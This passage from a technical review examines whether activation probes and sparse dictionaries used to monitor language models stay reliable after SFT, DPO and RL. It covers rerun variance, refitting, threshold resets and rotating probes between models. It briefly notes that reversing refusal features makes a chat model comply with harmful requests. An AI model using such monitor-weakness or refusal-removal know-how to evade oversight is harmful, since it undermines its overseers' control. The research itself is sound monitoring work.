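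The paper concludes that SFT rewrites a behaviour's geometry, while reward-based training mostly changes how the model uses the existing geometry. But the DPO models may simply have learned less. On the paper's two measures of sycophancy, the DPO model trained to be more sycophantic scored 0.370 and 0.474, and the one trained to be less sycophantic scored 0.342 and 0.436. The SFT models differed much more, with scores of 0.886 and 0.646 for the more sycophantic model and 0.442 and 0.330 for the less sycophantic one. The two DPO models trained on repetition also behaved similarly. If training in opposite directions produces nearly the same behaviour, we would expect the geometry to change little. When DPO followed SFT on the repetition data, the models' behaviour did differ, and overlap with the base model fell to about 0.60, compared with about 0.70 after SFT alone.

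The same experiment comes close to comparing frozen and refitted tools. Wang, Yang and colleagues measured how well the base model's directions separate examples with and without the fault in the new model, and divided this by the separation along the new model's own directions. The ratio was 0.81 to 0.97 after SFT and 1.00 to 1.10 after DPO. The measure grows with the square of the distance between the classes, so even the lowest SFT value corresponds to keeping about 90 per cent of that distance. The directions that SFT is supposed to have rewritten were therefore still quite usable.

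The content of the training responses can matter as much as the training objective. Nguyen and colleagues trained three base models to refuse harmful requests, separately with plain SFT, with SFT on responses that reason about safety before deciding, and with ORPO, which combines imitation of preferred responses with a penalty on rejected ones. In all three models, the refusal directions after plain SFT and after ORPO were more similar to each other than either was to the direction after SFT with reasoning. The ORPO runs used 11,179 prompts instead of 20,000, so the comparison is only partly controlled. The training method affects the refusal direction, but "SFT" covers procedures that can differ more from each other than from preference training.

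### Do the changed features matter?

Shi and colleagues also looked for features responsible for RL's improvement outside mathematics. In each of five multiple-choice tests, they took the questions that the base model got wrong and the RL model got right, and measured which features were stronger in the RL model at the last token. In Qwen3-4B, 50 features passed a cut-off in all five tests, and in Qwen2.5-7B, 16 did. Setting these features to zero made the RL models get 14 to 46 per cent of these questions wrong. Setting them to a high value made the base models answer 13 to 56 per cent correctly.

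Much of this effect comes from the choice of questions. On this selection, the base model starts at zero and the RL model at 100 per cent, so any disturbance that changes some answers will help the first and hurt the second. The researchers also ran the test on PIQA and LogiQA. On PIQA, which has two options per question, strengthening the features brought the base models to 28 and 33 per cent, although guessing would give 50. On LogiQA, which has four, they reached 23 and 24 per cent, about the level of guessing. Some of the original results are well above guessing, including the 56 per cent on SciQ. But without a comparison that strengthens the same number of random features, it is unclear how much the effect depends on these particular features.

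### One dictionary for thirteen checkpoints

A study with better controls suggests that RL makes more modest changes. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on mathematics with GRPO and saved 13 checkpoints, one every 50 steps from step 0 to step 600. They used the same TopK dictionary at every checkpoint, for layer 27 of the model's 28. It has 12,288 features, with 32 active at a time. Because the dictionary is fixed, feature 4,974 refers to the same direction at step 0 and at step 600.

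The researchers fitted this dictionary on activations from all 13 checkpoints together, so it is not quite frozen in the sense used so far. It could therefore learn a feature that only appears late in training, which a dictionary fitted on the starting model would miss. But because it had already been adapted to the later checkpoints, its good performance on them is weak evidence of how a monitor fitted before training would have performed. Unexplained variance rose only from 52.1 to 53.9 per cent, though the dictionary missed more than half of the variance throughout.

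For each feature, the researchers measured drift, the change in its average strength since the start of training. Only about ten features drifted substantially. The final checkpoint's active features had an overlap of 0.716 with the starting model's, so about 27 of the 32 were the same. The features that grew stronger respond to arithmetic operators, the edges of formulas, paragraph breaks and the start of a new step. Those that grew weaker respond to connecting phrases and to the people, objects and units in a problem.

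Most of the change was in how the model presented its answers. To earn the reward, the model had to put its final answer in a particular wrapper. Over the 600 steps, the share of responses with a valid wrapper rose from 9 to 53 per cent, and the share that was both correct and properly wrapped rose from 5 to 17.5 per cent. The share that was correct, with or without the wrapper, rose only from 27.5 to 31 per cent. Adding the directions of the strengthened features to the starting model had nearly the same effect as RL on all three figures, while adding random directions did not.

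When a feature for the objects in a problem weakens during training, the model may still represent those objects just as clearly, but at a lower strength or at other tokens. Fitting a probe for, say, the unit of the answer on the first and last checkpoints would test whether the objects have become harder to read.

The effect also depended on depth. With a separate dictionary for each layer, the largest drift of any feature was 0.013 at layers 6 and 13, 0.017 at layer 20, 0.032 at layer 24 and 0.060 at layer 27. Some increase is expected, because each layer's activation includes the changes made by earlier layers. But the crosscoders read only the middle layer of each model, so if RL acts mainly on late layers, they will also understate how much it changes the model. SFT's changes grow with depth too in Chopra's measurements, so only crosscoders at several layers could show whether the gap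 between SFT and RL narrows towards the output.

The two studies disagree about timing. Du, Tang and colleagues report that about 86 per cent of the strengthening happened in the first 50 steps, whereas Shi and colleagues describe RL as slow and gradual. The different starting points may explain part of this, since an instruction-tuned model has already been trained to present answers and may need only a few steps to adopt a new format. The amount of RL also matters. After 2,000 further steps at a constant learning rate, correct answers in any format rose from 30 to 41 per cent, so a short run shows mostly the formatting phase.

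Different RL algorithms may also change different features. Across four RL procedures, the rank correlation between feature drifts averaged 0.42. The lists of the most weakened features under GRPO and REINFORCE, a simpler algorithm, overlapped by 0.61, but the lists of the most strengthened features overlapped by only 0.28. Which features a developer should recheck after RL may therefore depend on the algorithm, though some of this disagreement could be ordinary variation between runs.

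### Where the variance goes

Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, compared methods without identifying any features. They ran 15,000 web texts through each checkpoint and recorded the last layer's activation at the last token. They then calculated how much variance these activations have along each of a set of perpendicular directions. If $p_i$ is the share of the variance along direction $i$, their first measure is

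$$\mathrm{RankMe} = \exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\Big),$$

which can be understood as the effective number of directions in use. If the variance is spread evenly over four directions, RankMe is 4. If one direction has 97 per cent and three others have 1 per cent each, it is 1.2. The other measure, αReQ, describes how quickly the variance falls off from the largest direction to the smallest. It is the exponent $\alpha$ that best fits

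$$\lambda_i \propto i^{-\alpha},$$

where $\lambda_i$ is the variance along the $i$-th largest direction. With $\alpha = 1$, the tenth direction has a tenth of the variance of the first, and with $\alpha = 2$ it has a hundredth.

In Tülu 3.1, a series of open checkpoints trained from Llama-3.1-8B, RankMe rose during SFT and again during DPO, then fell during RLVR while the model's answers became less varied. On a set of competition problems, the model after 2,400 steps of RLVR did better than the DPO checkpoint when each had 16 attempts per problem, but worse when each had 256. Li and colleagues call their findings mainly correlational. Since RLVR started from the DPO checkpoint, the order of the stages may also have affected the results.

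Neither measure shows whether RLVR makes a model easier to read. Suppose an activation has two numbers, each with a variance of 1, so that RankMe is 2. If training multiplies the first number by 10, the variances become 100 and 1, and RankMe drops to 1.06. A refitted linear probe can undo this by dividing the first number by 10, so it can read every concept exactly as well as before. Adding random noise in every direction could raise RankMe while making every concept harder to read.

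The researchers found the same thing in a real model. When they kept only the ten highest-variance directions in Pythia-1B's representations, its accuracy on SciQ fell from 0.838 to 0.225, while removing the top directions had little effect. Much of what the model needs therefore lies in directions that contribute little to the total variance. Linear probes can use these directions, but sparse dictionaries may neglect them because their training rewards reconstructing large components. Compression by RLVR could reduce the variance that a refitted dictionary leaves unexplained without making any concept easier to find, since a few features could reconstruct more of the total.

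### Reading one model after every stage

Models released after each training stage show how the methods act in the order developers use them. Ravulapalli and Chadha tested OLMo-2-7B after each of its stages on a memory task. The model reads a list of names paired with words, followed by distracting text, and must then give the word paired with one of the names. The base model got 194 of 400 questions wrong. This fell to 58 after SFT, 49 after DPO, and 48 after RLVR. A probe's accuracy at identifying the correct word rose from 0.787 to 0.953 with SFT and then levelled off. The probe reads the position just before the answer, so the increase may mean that the model now retrieves the word there rather than that it remembers the list better. The paper's public release does not include the underlying measurements for these stages.

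Other concepts follow a similar pattern. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) reports that truth probes made fewer errors on Olmo 3 after SFT, after DPO and after the final stage than on the base model, at both 7 and 32 billion parameters and regardless of how many labelled examples were used to fit them. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, the probe direction rotated between the base model and SFT but hardly at all afterwards, in both the smaller and the larger Olmo. It rotated less in the larger model, where its cosine with the base model's direction was 0.83.

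The models' answers also changed mostly during SFT. Laubrock measured how well answers separated human from AI-written textbook summaries, on a scale where 0 is chance and negative values mean the model ranks the texts the wrong way round. For OLMo 2, the score fell from −0.12 to −0.50 with SFT and was −0.44 at the end. For Apertus 1.5, an open model whose developers applied RL before DPO, it fell from 0.43 to −0.04 with SFT and then stayed near zero. Exceptions included the chat version of Olmo 3, whose score on short messages fell from −0.09 to −0.30 during DPO.

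The Olmo and Tülu releases use DPO for the preference stage, so they provide little evidence about RLHF with a separate reward model. They also cannot show that preference training and RL inherently make only small changes to a model, because SFT always comes first. Once the model answers in the style of an assistant, the later stages have less left to change.

Runs that apply RL directly to a base model avoid this problem. The developers of Olmo 3 released one such model, a 7-billion-parameter version trained with GRPO on code alone, with no SFT. During that training, the accuracy of Ravulapalli and Chadha's frozen probe fell from 0.864 to 0.714, while probes refitted at each checkpoint fell from the same starting accuracy to 0.792. These figures suggest that the information became somewhat harder to read even with a new probe. But their paper reports elsewhere that refitted probes showed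 no trend during this training, and it does not reconcile the two results. Tsatsos's RL-only models had barely changed from their base models, so how much RL a model receives may matter more than whether it receives any.

Researchers can also use Olmo 3 to separate the effects of topic and method. According to *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, a 2026 paper, Olmo 3's developers applied RL to the same base model in four runs, with rewards for mathematics, code, following instructions and general tasks, using about 105,000 prompts for each. The topic changes between these runs, but the method and starting checkpoint don't. The release's chat and reasoning versions are less suitable for this comparison, because SFT for the chat version began from the reasoning version's SFT checkpoint rather than the base model.

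Researchers could use the same set of frozen and refitted probes to read all four RL models on the same neutral text. They could also vary the method by applying SFT to the base model, using correct solutions from the mathematics and code runs. The SFT and RL models for each topic would then have learned from much the same text, so any remaining difference between them would be harder to attribute to who wrote that text.

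## How far two runs of the same training differ

Even if researchers read all four of those Olmo 3 models with the same probes, they would have only one run per topic. If a probe did worse on the code model than on the mathematics model, a second code run might not show that difference. The random seed sets the order of the training examples and the starting values of any added weights, and both affect the final model. Chopra's study of four tasks and Shi and colleagues' comparison of SFT with RL also didn't repeat any recipe (the data, method and settings together).

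The usual error bars do not cover variation between training runs. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports scores on a 1,000-question benchmark for runs of one fine-tuning recipe that differed only in seed. The choice of questions gives an uncertainty of ±3.4 percentage points, but the variation between runs was about twice as large. Adding test questions would reduce the uncertainty from the choice of questions but not the variation between runs.

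### A graph of features that are active together

Chen, Le and colleagues (2026), in *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry*, measured how training runs differ inside the model. They trained Qwen3-1.7B on function calling, the same kind of task as Chopra's tool calls, with several runs each of SFT, DPO and GRPO. The SFT and DPO runs used LoRA, while GRPO updated all the weights. They read every checkpoint with the same two frozen dictionaries, fitted on the base model at layers 14 and 22.

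The texts were 500 general passages, read at the last token. Each dictionary has 50 active features at a time, so each text gives up to 2,500 pairs of an active layer-14 feature and an active layer-22 feature. Chen and colleagues multiplied the two strengths in each pair and averaged over the texts:

$$w_{ij} = \frac{1}{500}\sum_x z_i^{(14)}(x)\, z_j^{(22)}(x),$$

counting only the 2,000 largest products in each text. The 10,000 pairs with the highest averages are the edges of the checkpoint's graph, $E$. The distance between two checkpoints is

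$$D = 1 - \frac{|E \cap E'|}{|E \cup E'|}.$$

If two graphs of 10,000 edges each share 9,700 edges, they have 10,300 distinct edges between them, and the distance is $1 - 9{,}700/10{,}300 = 0.058$.

The rerun range in the table goes from the smallest to the largest distance between two runs of the same recipe. A run is outside this range if it is further from the base model than any two reruns are from each other.

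| Training | Rerun range | Distance from base | Runs outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, Qwen3-1.7B | 0.0344–0.0381 | 0.0571–0.0615 | 5 of 5 |
| SFT, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.0222–0.0257 | 0.0442–0.0452 | 4 of 4 |
| DPO, 12 steps | 0.0298–0.0325 | 0.0317–0.0336 | 3 of 4 |
| DPO, 29 steps | 0.0303–0.0334 | 0.0317–0.0356 | 1 of 4 |
| DPO, 60 steps | 0.0294–0.0329 | 0.0317–0.0367 | 3 of 4 |
| GRPO, 100–300 steps | 0.0354–0.0394 | 0.0338–0.0386 | 0 of 5 |

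SFT on Qwen replaced about 300 of the base model's 10,000 edges, but two SFT runs also differed from each other in about 180 edges. A single run is not enough to tell which of the 300 changes a second run would repeat. Still, SFT clearly changed the graph by more than chance, and the result held on Llama-3.1-8B with a different family of dictionaries.

The range of distances between reruns applies only to the training recipe that produced it. When Chen and colleagues updated all of Qwen's weights during SFT instead of using LoRA, the reruns were 0.095 to 0.126 apart and 0.308 to 0.319 from the base model. A distance of 0.1 between reruns is therefore within the range for full fine-tuning, though it would be far outside the range for LoRA.

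DPO is at the edge of its range at every step count, and GRPO is within its range. The model did learn from GRPO, since its accuracy on held-out function calls rose from 53 to about 89 per cent. The GRPO range is also easy to fall within, because the five runs differ in length and one had a different reward, which probably pushes them further apart. Chen and colleagues therefore report that they did not detect a change from GRPO, without concluding that there was none.

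The graph may be too unstable to detect light training. When Chen and colleagues rebuilt the base model's graph on another type of GPU, with the same weights, texts and code, the new graph was 0.037 from the old one, a distance as large as those for DPO and GRPO. Rounding probably caused the difference by reordering pairs near the 10,000-edge cutoff. Almost any small disturbance may therefore produce a distance of about 0.035, which would explain why DPO's distance hardly grew between 12 and 60 steps. An earlier version of the analysis mixed GPU types, and in it the number of DPO runs outside the range rose from none to two to four as training got longer. The pattern disappeared when every graph was built on one type of GPU, and Chen and colleagues withdrew the claim.

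The cutoff explains only part of this. They also tried four measures that don't depend only on which edges pass the cutoff, and two of these don't use a dictionary. Every SFT run was outside its range on all four measures. For DPO at 29 steps, between zero and three of the four runs were outside, depending on the measure. For GRPO, at most one of the five runs was.

### What a few reruns can certify

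SFT's distance from the base is about 18 standard deviations above the average distance between reruns, but that standard deviation comes from six distances among only four runs. Chen and colleagues prove that the number of runs limits the strength of the evidence, however large the effect.

If training changes the graph no more than chance does, the base model is in effect one more run. With $k$ reruns there are then $k + 1$ checkpoints, and swapping their labels makes no difference. A checkpoint is the odd one out if it is further from every other checkpoint than any two of the others are from each other.

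Two checkpoints cannot both be the odd one out. If A and C were, take any third checkpoint, G. Since A is the odd one out, the distance from A to G must be larger than the distance from C to G. Since C is too, the distance from C to G must be larger than the distance from A to G, which is a contradiction. So at most one of the $k + 1$ checkpoints is the odd one out, and each is equally likely to be it:

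$$P(\text{the base model is the odd one out}) \le \frac{1}{k+1}.$$

With $k = 4$ there are five checkpoints, so the bound is 1/5, and this argument alone cannot give a p-value below 0.2 even if all four runs are far outside the range. The six pairwise distances don't help, because they all come from the same four runs. Reaching 0.05 takes 19 reruns. Chen and colleagues later ran SFT 20 times, and all 20 runs were outside the range, which gives 1/21, or 0.048. The premise is an idealisation, since every run starts from the base model and the base model is not really a run.

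Comparing two recipes directly needs fewer runs. After 29 steps each, the four SFT models were 0.057 to 0.061 from the base and the four DPO models were 0.032 to 0.036 from it. The gap between the groups is at least five times the spread within either. There are 70 ways to label four of the eight runs as SFT, and only two of them put every run of one method farther from the base than every run of the other. If the method made no difference, the probability of such a separation would be at most 2/70, or 0.029.

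This calculation was not part of the original plan. The two recipes differ in more than their objective. SFT's learning rate was ten times as high as DPO's, and SFT trained on 900 examples while DPO trained on 398 pairs. SFT's larger steps probably account for part of the gap, as they may in Shi and colleagues' comparison of SFT with RL.

### A property of the base model

Rerunning the training doesn't protect against the simpler mistake of examining only the trained model. In the GRPO model's graph, the top 1 per cent of active layer-22 features receive 42.9 per cent of the edge weight. Shuffling the weights among the base graph's edges gives about 33 per cent, so the concentration is greater than chance would produce. A researcher might well attribute it to RL, particularly since RL is often expected to narrow what a model does.

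But the figure for the base model, which had no RL, is 42.7 per cent. Chen and colleagues call this comparison a matched-base control. It means computing the same statistic on the base model, with the same dictionary and texts, and attributing only the difference to training. Here the difference is 0.2 percentage points. The control can also show a real change. In Gemma 2 2B, the figure is 34.7 per cent for the base model and about 6 points higher for the chat version, though some of the increase may be due to running a chat model on text without its chat template.

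### Does the changed structure matter?

A change that passes both checks may still have little to do with how easily the activations can be read. The frozen layer-22 dictionary left the same 5.9 per cent of the variance unexplained in the base, SFT and GRPO models, so by that score SFT had not made the activations harder to read. Chen and colleagues also replaced the dictionaries with random directions, and SFT stood out about as clearly as before. The graph therefore shows that activations have moved, but it reveals little about the concepts that the features are supposed to represent.

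They also tested whether the changed edges affect the model's predictions. They took the layer-14 features whose edges appeared only in the SFT graph, replaced their contributions with those from another text, and measured how much the next-token prediction changed on 4,816 new texts. With the full graphs of 10,000 edges, the effect in the SFT model was 12 times that of random features active about equally often, or 3.5 times when they compared medians. If SFT had built a new mechanism around these features, their effect should be larger in the SFT model than in the base model, relative to that of the features found only in the base graph. It was slightly smaller, by 0.016 nats against a total effect of 0.37. The difference was also negative with a smaller graph of 5,000 edges. At 2,000 edges, the base model's own features had no more effect than random ones, which ruled out the comparison,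 and under the rules fixed in advance the overall verdict was "mixed".

### When the tool varies too

Chen and colleagues used the same dictionaries throughout, so differences in fitting could not affect their comparisons. Refitting a dictionary on each checkpoint introduces those differences. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, fitted dictionaries on the same model with the same data in the same order, changing only the seed. They paired each feature with a counterpart in the other dictionary and counted it as shared if the pair's encoder directions and decoder directions both had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Only 42 per cent of features were shared on Pythia 160M, and 30 per cent on Llama 3 8B with a larger dictionary. A dictionary fitted on a code model could therefore share only 30 per cent of its features with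 one fitted on the base model even if code training had changed nothing.

*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) compared 96 TopK dictionaries for one layer of GPT-2 and found that a feature had, on average, a 75 per cent chance of reappearing in another dictionary. This figure is higher, but the study compared only decoder directions, a looser standard, and used a different model and dictionary size. About half of the features came back in nearly every run and a tenth in almost none. The unstable features were active less often, tended to respond to fragments of words or punctuation, and contributed little to reconstruction, but together they covered much the same region of activation space in every run. If a feature is missing after a refit, the new dictionary may therefore only have divided the same region differently.

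Longer fitting does not remove the problem. About 8 per cent of features were still unstable after 10 billion tokens. Older dictionaries with a penalty on strengths had almost no unstable features, but they explained less of the variance.

Scores for dictionary quality also vary. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, repeated a standard set of tests five times on one unchanged Gemma 2 2B dictionary. One test measures how accurately the single best feature identifies a concept. Two scores on this test had to differ by 3.5 percentage points for the difference to be reliable when the test used five datasets, but by only 0.4 points when it used 113. Chanin then fitted four variants of one dictionary design with three seeds each. Only seven of 34 scores reliably distinguished the variants, and four of those seven measured reconstruction.

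Two dictionaries can also disagree more on some test texts than on others. In a model with a million parameters, Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026, *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*) found 2.6 per cent more disagreement on stories about families than on stories about animals. In three larger models, with ten dictionaries each, the intervals for this difference included zero.

### How many runs a comparison of domains needs

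To attribute a difference in legibility to code or mathematics, a researcher has to compare it with the spread among runs on the same domain. This would mean refitting a probe on every run and checking whether the code and mathematics scores overlap. For graphs, the researcher would check whether code models are further from mathematics models than from other code models. Distance from the base model is not enough for this. Both domains could move the model further than their own reruns differ, yet move it in the same way, and they could also move it equally far but in different ways.

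Three runs per domain are too few because, as *Corrective Diffusion Language Models* (2025) points out, a two-sided rank test on two groups of three cannot give a p-value below 0.10, even if the groups separate completely. With four runs per domain, the p-value can be as low as 0.029, which is enough for one comparison. Code, mathematics and chat make three pairwise comparisons, so a cautious threshold would be 0.05/3, or 0.017. Five runs per domain could meet it ($2/252 = 0.008$). The eight advice subjects that Wang and colleagues used at OpenAI make 28 pairwise comparisons, which would require seven runs per subject, or 56 in all.

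Fitting three dictionaries on each of five code models gives a steadier score for each model but doesn't add training runs, so the researcher should average the three scores and treat the sample as five. If the groups' scores overlap, the domains may have similar effects, or the experiment may be too small to detect a difference. To conclude that domain makes no practical difference, the researcher has to decide beforehand what size of difference is too small to matter.

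The range of distances between reruns has to come from the same kind of text as the comparison. On function-calling prompts, the text closest to the training data, Chen and colleagues found distances of 0.18 to 0.33 between GRPO runs, far more than on general text. The SFT model was 0.29 from the base, within that range, so on these prompts the change from SFT could not be distinguished from variation between runs, though it was obvious on other text.

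## Using a tool fitted on one checkpoint on its siblings

Variation between runs matters to a researcher studying the general effects of training on code or mathematics, but an operator monitoring one new checkpoint only needs to know whether the existing tool works on it. The operator can use the tool unchanged, adjust it or refit it. Reusing the tool unchanged takes no extra work at first, but it will keep producing readings even after it has stopped working. Adjusting it, by moving a threshold or mapping the new model's activations onto the old model's, usually requires some text but no new labels. Refitting is the safest choice, and the effort required depends on the tool.

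Fitting a probe takes little computing. Most of the work is in labelling text and running it through the new model. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) describes a probe that Reflection AI built to detect cyber misuse of its language model Beam. The probe has only about 350,000 parameters, but the team trained it on more than a million labelled passages from conversations with AI agents. To obtain the activations, they ran every conversation through Beam, including those that other models had written. Since the labels describe the text, Reflection AI could reuse them for Beam's successor and would only have to run the conversations again. It would need to have kept the conversations, though, and they may gradually stop resembling what newer models write. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* reports that, in Google's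 experience, training directly on long prompts raises the cost of a probe more than tenfold.

### A cheap refit for dictionaries

The main burden of fitting a dictionary is the amount of text required, and the researchers who ran the first transfer tests in 2024 found a way to reduce it. They had fitted a dictionary for Mistral-7B's chat version on 800 million tokens. They then took the base model's dictionary and continued fitting it on the chat model's activations for 5 million tokens, 0.6 per cent as many. The updated dictionary reconstructed the chat model's activations about as well as the one fitted from scratch, with fewer active features per token. It also handled the very large activations on which the base model's dictionary had failed before the extra fitting.

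This was a first attempt on one layer of one model, and the researchers did not check whether people could interpret the refitted features equally well. Continuing the fit does help with interpretation, because each feature starts out as the old feature with the same number, so its old label is a reasonable guess that someone can check. Comparing each feature's direction before and after the refit would show which labels to check first.

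A refit may be worthwhile even when the old dictionary scores well. Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, studied refusal in the chat version of Gemma 2 2B with dictionaries fitted on the base model. To see what they might be missing, they continued fitting the dictionaries for layers 12 to 16 on conversations and compared the two versions. Their main score was recovered loss, the share of the damage from deleting an activation that the reconstruction avoids:

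$$\text{recovered loss} = \frac{L_{\mathrm{deleted}} - L_{\mathrm{rebuilt}}}{L_{\mathrm{deleted}} - L_{\mathrm{unmodified}}}.$$

On the chat model's own answers, the base dictionaries recovered 98 to 99 per cent and the refitted ones about 100 per cent. But when Yeo and colleagues reconstructed the refusal direction, the base version's reconstruction had a cosine similarity of only 0.86 with the true direction, compared with 0.98 for the refitted version's. If a researcher tried to switch off refusal by removing the reconstructed direction from the activations, 26 per cent of the true refusal component would remain with the base version ($1 - 0.86^2$) and 4 per cent with the refitted one.

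Recovered loss can hide this because it averages over all tokens, and few of them depend on refusal. It is also insensitive because it compares the loss a dictionary adds with the much larger loss added by deleting the activation. The chat model's loss on its own answers was 0.299 without a dictionary. The base dictionaries raised it by 0.13 to 0.18, and the refitted ones by 0.02 to 0.04. But if deletion raised the loss by 10, both kinds would recover more than 98 per cent. Added loss would therefore have been a better warning sign here, though it could not have shown that refusal was affected.

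The base dictionaries were still useful. Yeo and colleagues used them to find 20 features per prompt that, when reversed, made the chat model more likely to comply with harmful requests. OpenAI's researchers similarly found an informative feature with a dictionary fitted on base GPT-4o. A frozen dictionary can be used to find features that influence a behaviour even if it doesn't capture all of that behaviour.

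### Resetting a threshold and realigning activations

The simplest way to adjust a probe is to change its threshold. Shire and Kim ran 1,000 stored harmless prompts through each updated model and set the threshold so that 1 per cent of them scored above it. In nine comparisons, the false-positive rate on other harmless prompts was between 0.98 and 1.02 times its target.

If the order of the scores has deteriorated, a new threshold is not enough, but an operator can try to map the new activations back to the old model's coordinates. Duan ran the same unlabelled prompts through both models, fitted a matrix $A$ that turns the new activations into approximations of the old ones, and applied the old probe to the result:

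$$s = w \cdot A\,h_B(x) + b.$$

Of 216 combinations of model, monitor, update, layer and seed, 111 needed repair, and the mapping repaired all of them. The criterion was lenient, since a probe counted as repaired if it regained half of its lost AUC or reached 0.70, but the average results exceeded it. Probes for personal information, which had lost 0.13 to 0.15 AUC, returned to between 0.853 and 0.861, compared with 0.855 before the update.

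Other tests are less encouraging. Shire and Kim cite a study of OLMo-3 and Qwen3 in which label-free alignment recovered much of the gap between frozen and refitted probes but sometimes made the probe worse. In their own tests, realigned probes still ranked prompts well, but their false-positive rates were often far from the target. The rate was off by more than a factor of 1.5 in all 27 cases with a map fitted by ridge regression, which allows any linear map but penalises large weights, and in 13 cases with a rotation. An operator who realigns a probe should therefore also reset its threshold.

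### Rotating a probe into another model

Mapping can work even between unrelated models. In *Train Once, Transfer Where?*, Alpman and Altun (2026) moved probes between the 30 ordered pairs of six models from the Qwen, Gemma, Llama and OLMo families. This is harder than moving a probe between siblings, partly because some of the models differ in width.

They ran 600 unlabelled sentences from a reading-comprehension dataset through both models. Let $a_i$ and $b_i$ be the activations for sentence $i$ in the old and new model, each with its model's average subtracted. For two models of equal width, the method looks for the matrix $R$ that minimises

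$$\sum_{i=1}^{600} \lVert R\,a_i - b_i \rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad R^\top R = I.$$

Under this condition, $R$ may rotate or reflect the activations but may not stretch or shrink them. The probe for the new model is then $w_B = R\,w_A$. In the earlier example with "cat" and "dog", $R$ would swap the two numbers, turning the probe $(1, -1)$ into $(-1, 1)$. The new activation $(1, 3)$ then gets a score of 2, as in the first checkpoint. In a real model, 600 sentences determine the map in at most 599 directions, and the map discards any part of the probe outside them.

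Alpman and Altun compared several ways of fitting the probe on the old model. The simplest, the mean-difference probe, uses the average positive activation minus the average negative one. Other methods also account for how much the activations vary in each direction. The table gives AUCs for the 12 pairs among the Qwen and Gemma models. "Native" means a probe of the same kind fitted on the new model.

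| Task | Mean difference, transferred | Mean difference, native | Variance-corrected, transferred | Variance-corrected, native | Logistic, transferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful or benign request (hh-rlhf) | 0.978 | 0.980 | 0.940 | 0.965 | 0.978 |
| Unsafe or safe prompt (XSTest) | 0.970 | 0.976 | 0.866 | 0.916 | 0.911 |
| True or false answer (TruthfulQA) | 0.824 | 0.873 | 0.602 | 0.853 | 0.802 |
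| Hard or easy problem (MATH-500) | 0.776 | 0.787 | 0.608 | 0.736 | 0.705 |

A small example shows why the simplest probe, the mean-difference probe, can transfer best. Suppose that two classes in the old model differ along two directions. Along the wide direction, their means are 3 units apart and the standard deviation within each class is 3. Along the narrow direction, the means are 0.3 units apart and the standard deviation is 0.1. A variance-corrected probe divides each difference by the variance, which gives weights of 0.33 and 30, so it relies almost entirely on the narrow direction and has an AUC of 0.99. The mean-difference probe has weights of 3 and 0.3, so it relies mostly on the wide direction and has an AUC of only 0.76. Now suppose the rotation maps the wide direction correctly but maps the narrow one to a direction with the same standard deviation and no difference between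 the classes. The variance-corrected probe's AUC falls to 0.59, while the mean-difference probe's stays at 0.76.

Real models seem to behave this way. High-variance directions matched better between models than low-variance ones in every pair and on all four tasks. Corrected probes were also unstable within a single model. When Alpman and Altun fitted a fairly strongly corrected probe on each half of the training data, the two probes had a cosine similarity of 0.08 to 0.18, compared with 0.78 to 0.97 for mean-difference probes. On TruthfulQA, however, a lightly corrected probe had a higher AUC than the mean-difference probe on the model both were fitted on (0.93 versus 0.87), although it transferred slightly worse.

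### Why a closer fit can transfer worse

Probes moved with a rotation and one overall scaling factor did better on the four tasks than probes moved with ridge regression, a more flexible map. Their average AUC was 0.891, against 0.870 for the ridge map. But the ridge map fitted the activations better. With 20,000 sentences, it explained 66 per cent of the variation in held-out activations, against 41 per cent for the rotation.

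The ridge map fits better partly because it shrinks whatever it cannot predict. Suppose a component has a standard deviation of 1 in both models and the correlation between the two is 0.2. The prediction with the least squared error is then 0.2 times the component's value in the other model, so most of the component disappears. A rotation keeps the component at full size, which makes the fit worse but leaves the component available to the probe. Alpman and Altun found that ridge regression shrank the quarter of directions with the least variance about seven times as much as the quarter with the most. The highest-variance quarter held 97 per cent of the variance in the sentences used for fitting, but about 40 per cent of the MATH-500 probe's squared length lay outside it. A map's fit on ordinary sentences is therefore a poor guide to whether a particular probe will work after the move.

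*Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (Bakker and Louizos, 2026) transfers probes without fitting a map. It describes each input by the angles between its activations and those of several hundred shared examples. A probe fitted on these angles can run on any model that has processed the same examples. On average, transferred probes kept at least 85 per cent of the AUC above 0.5. But on TruthfulQA their AUC fell from 0.89 to 0.73, while a probe of the same kind fitted on the new model reached 0.89.

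In Alpman and Altun's comparison, the rotation did better than the angles, with a typical AUC of 0.82 against 0.71 when both methods used logistic probes. However, they took the shared examples from the reading-comprehension sentences, whereas Bakker and Louizos take them from the task's own training data. The comparison may therefore understate how well the angles work when used as intended.

An operator who has kept the labelled texts usually needs none of this. A rotated probe did about as well as a new one fitted on at most 4 labelled examples for XSTest, 19 for hh-rlhf, 21 for TruthfulQA and 57 for MATH-500. Alpman and Altun recommend refitting when the texts are available and rotating only when they have been deleted or cannot be shared.

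### Labels about the input and labels about the model

Some labels, such as whether a request is harmful, are the same for every model. Others depend on the model, such as whether it will give in to a user's mistaken opinion, or the estimates that Shrivastava and Holtzman studied. Alpman and Altun tested a label of the second kind with prompts in which a user states an opinion, counting a prompt as positive if the model changed its answer to agree. When probes were fitted on a sibling checkpoint instead of the one being tested, AUC fell from 0.78 to 0.71 for mean-difference probes and from 0.82 to 0.62 for logistic probes.

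To find out whether probes scored lower on the other model because their direction no longer fitted or because the two models behaved differently, the researchers kept each probe on its original model and scored it against the other model's behaviour. On prompts where the user's opinion contradicted both models' own answers, the mean-difference probe had an AUC of 0.913 against its own model's behaviour, 0.800 against the other model's, and 0.798 after the rotation. Nearly all of the loss on these prompts was therefore due to differences in when the two models gave in to the user. Over all the prompts, however, about two thirds of the average loss came from the direction no longer fitting. These shares are rough, because the test covers only 32 claims and four models.

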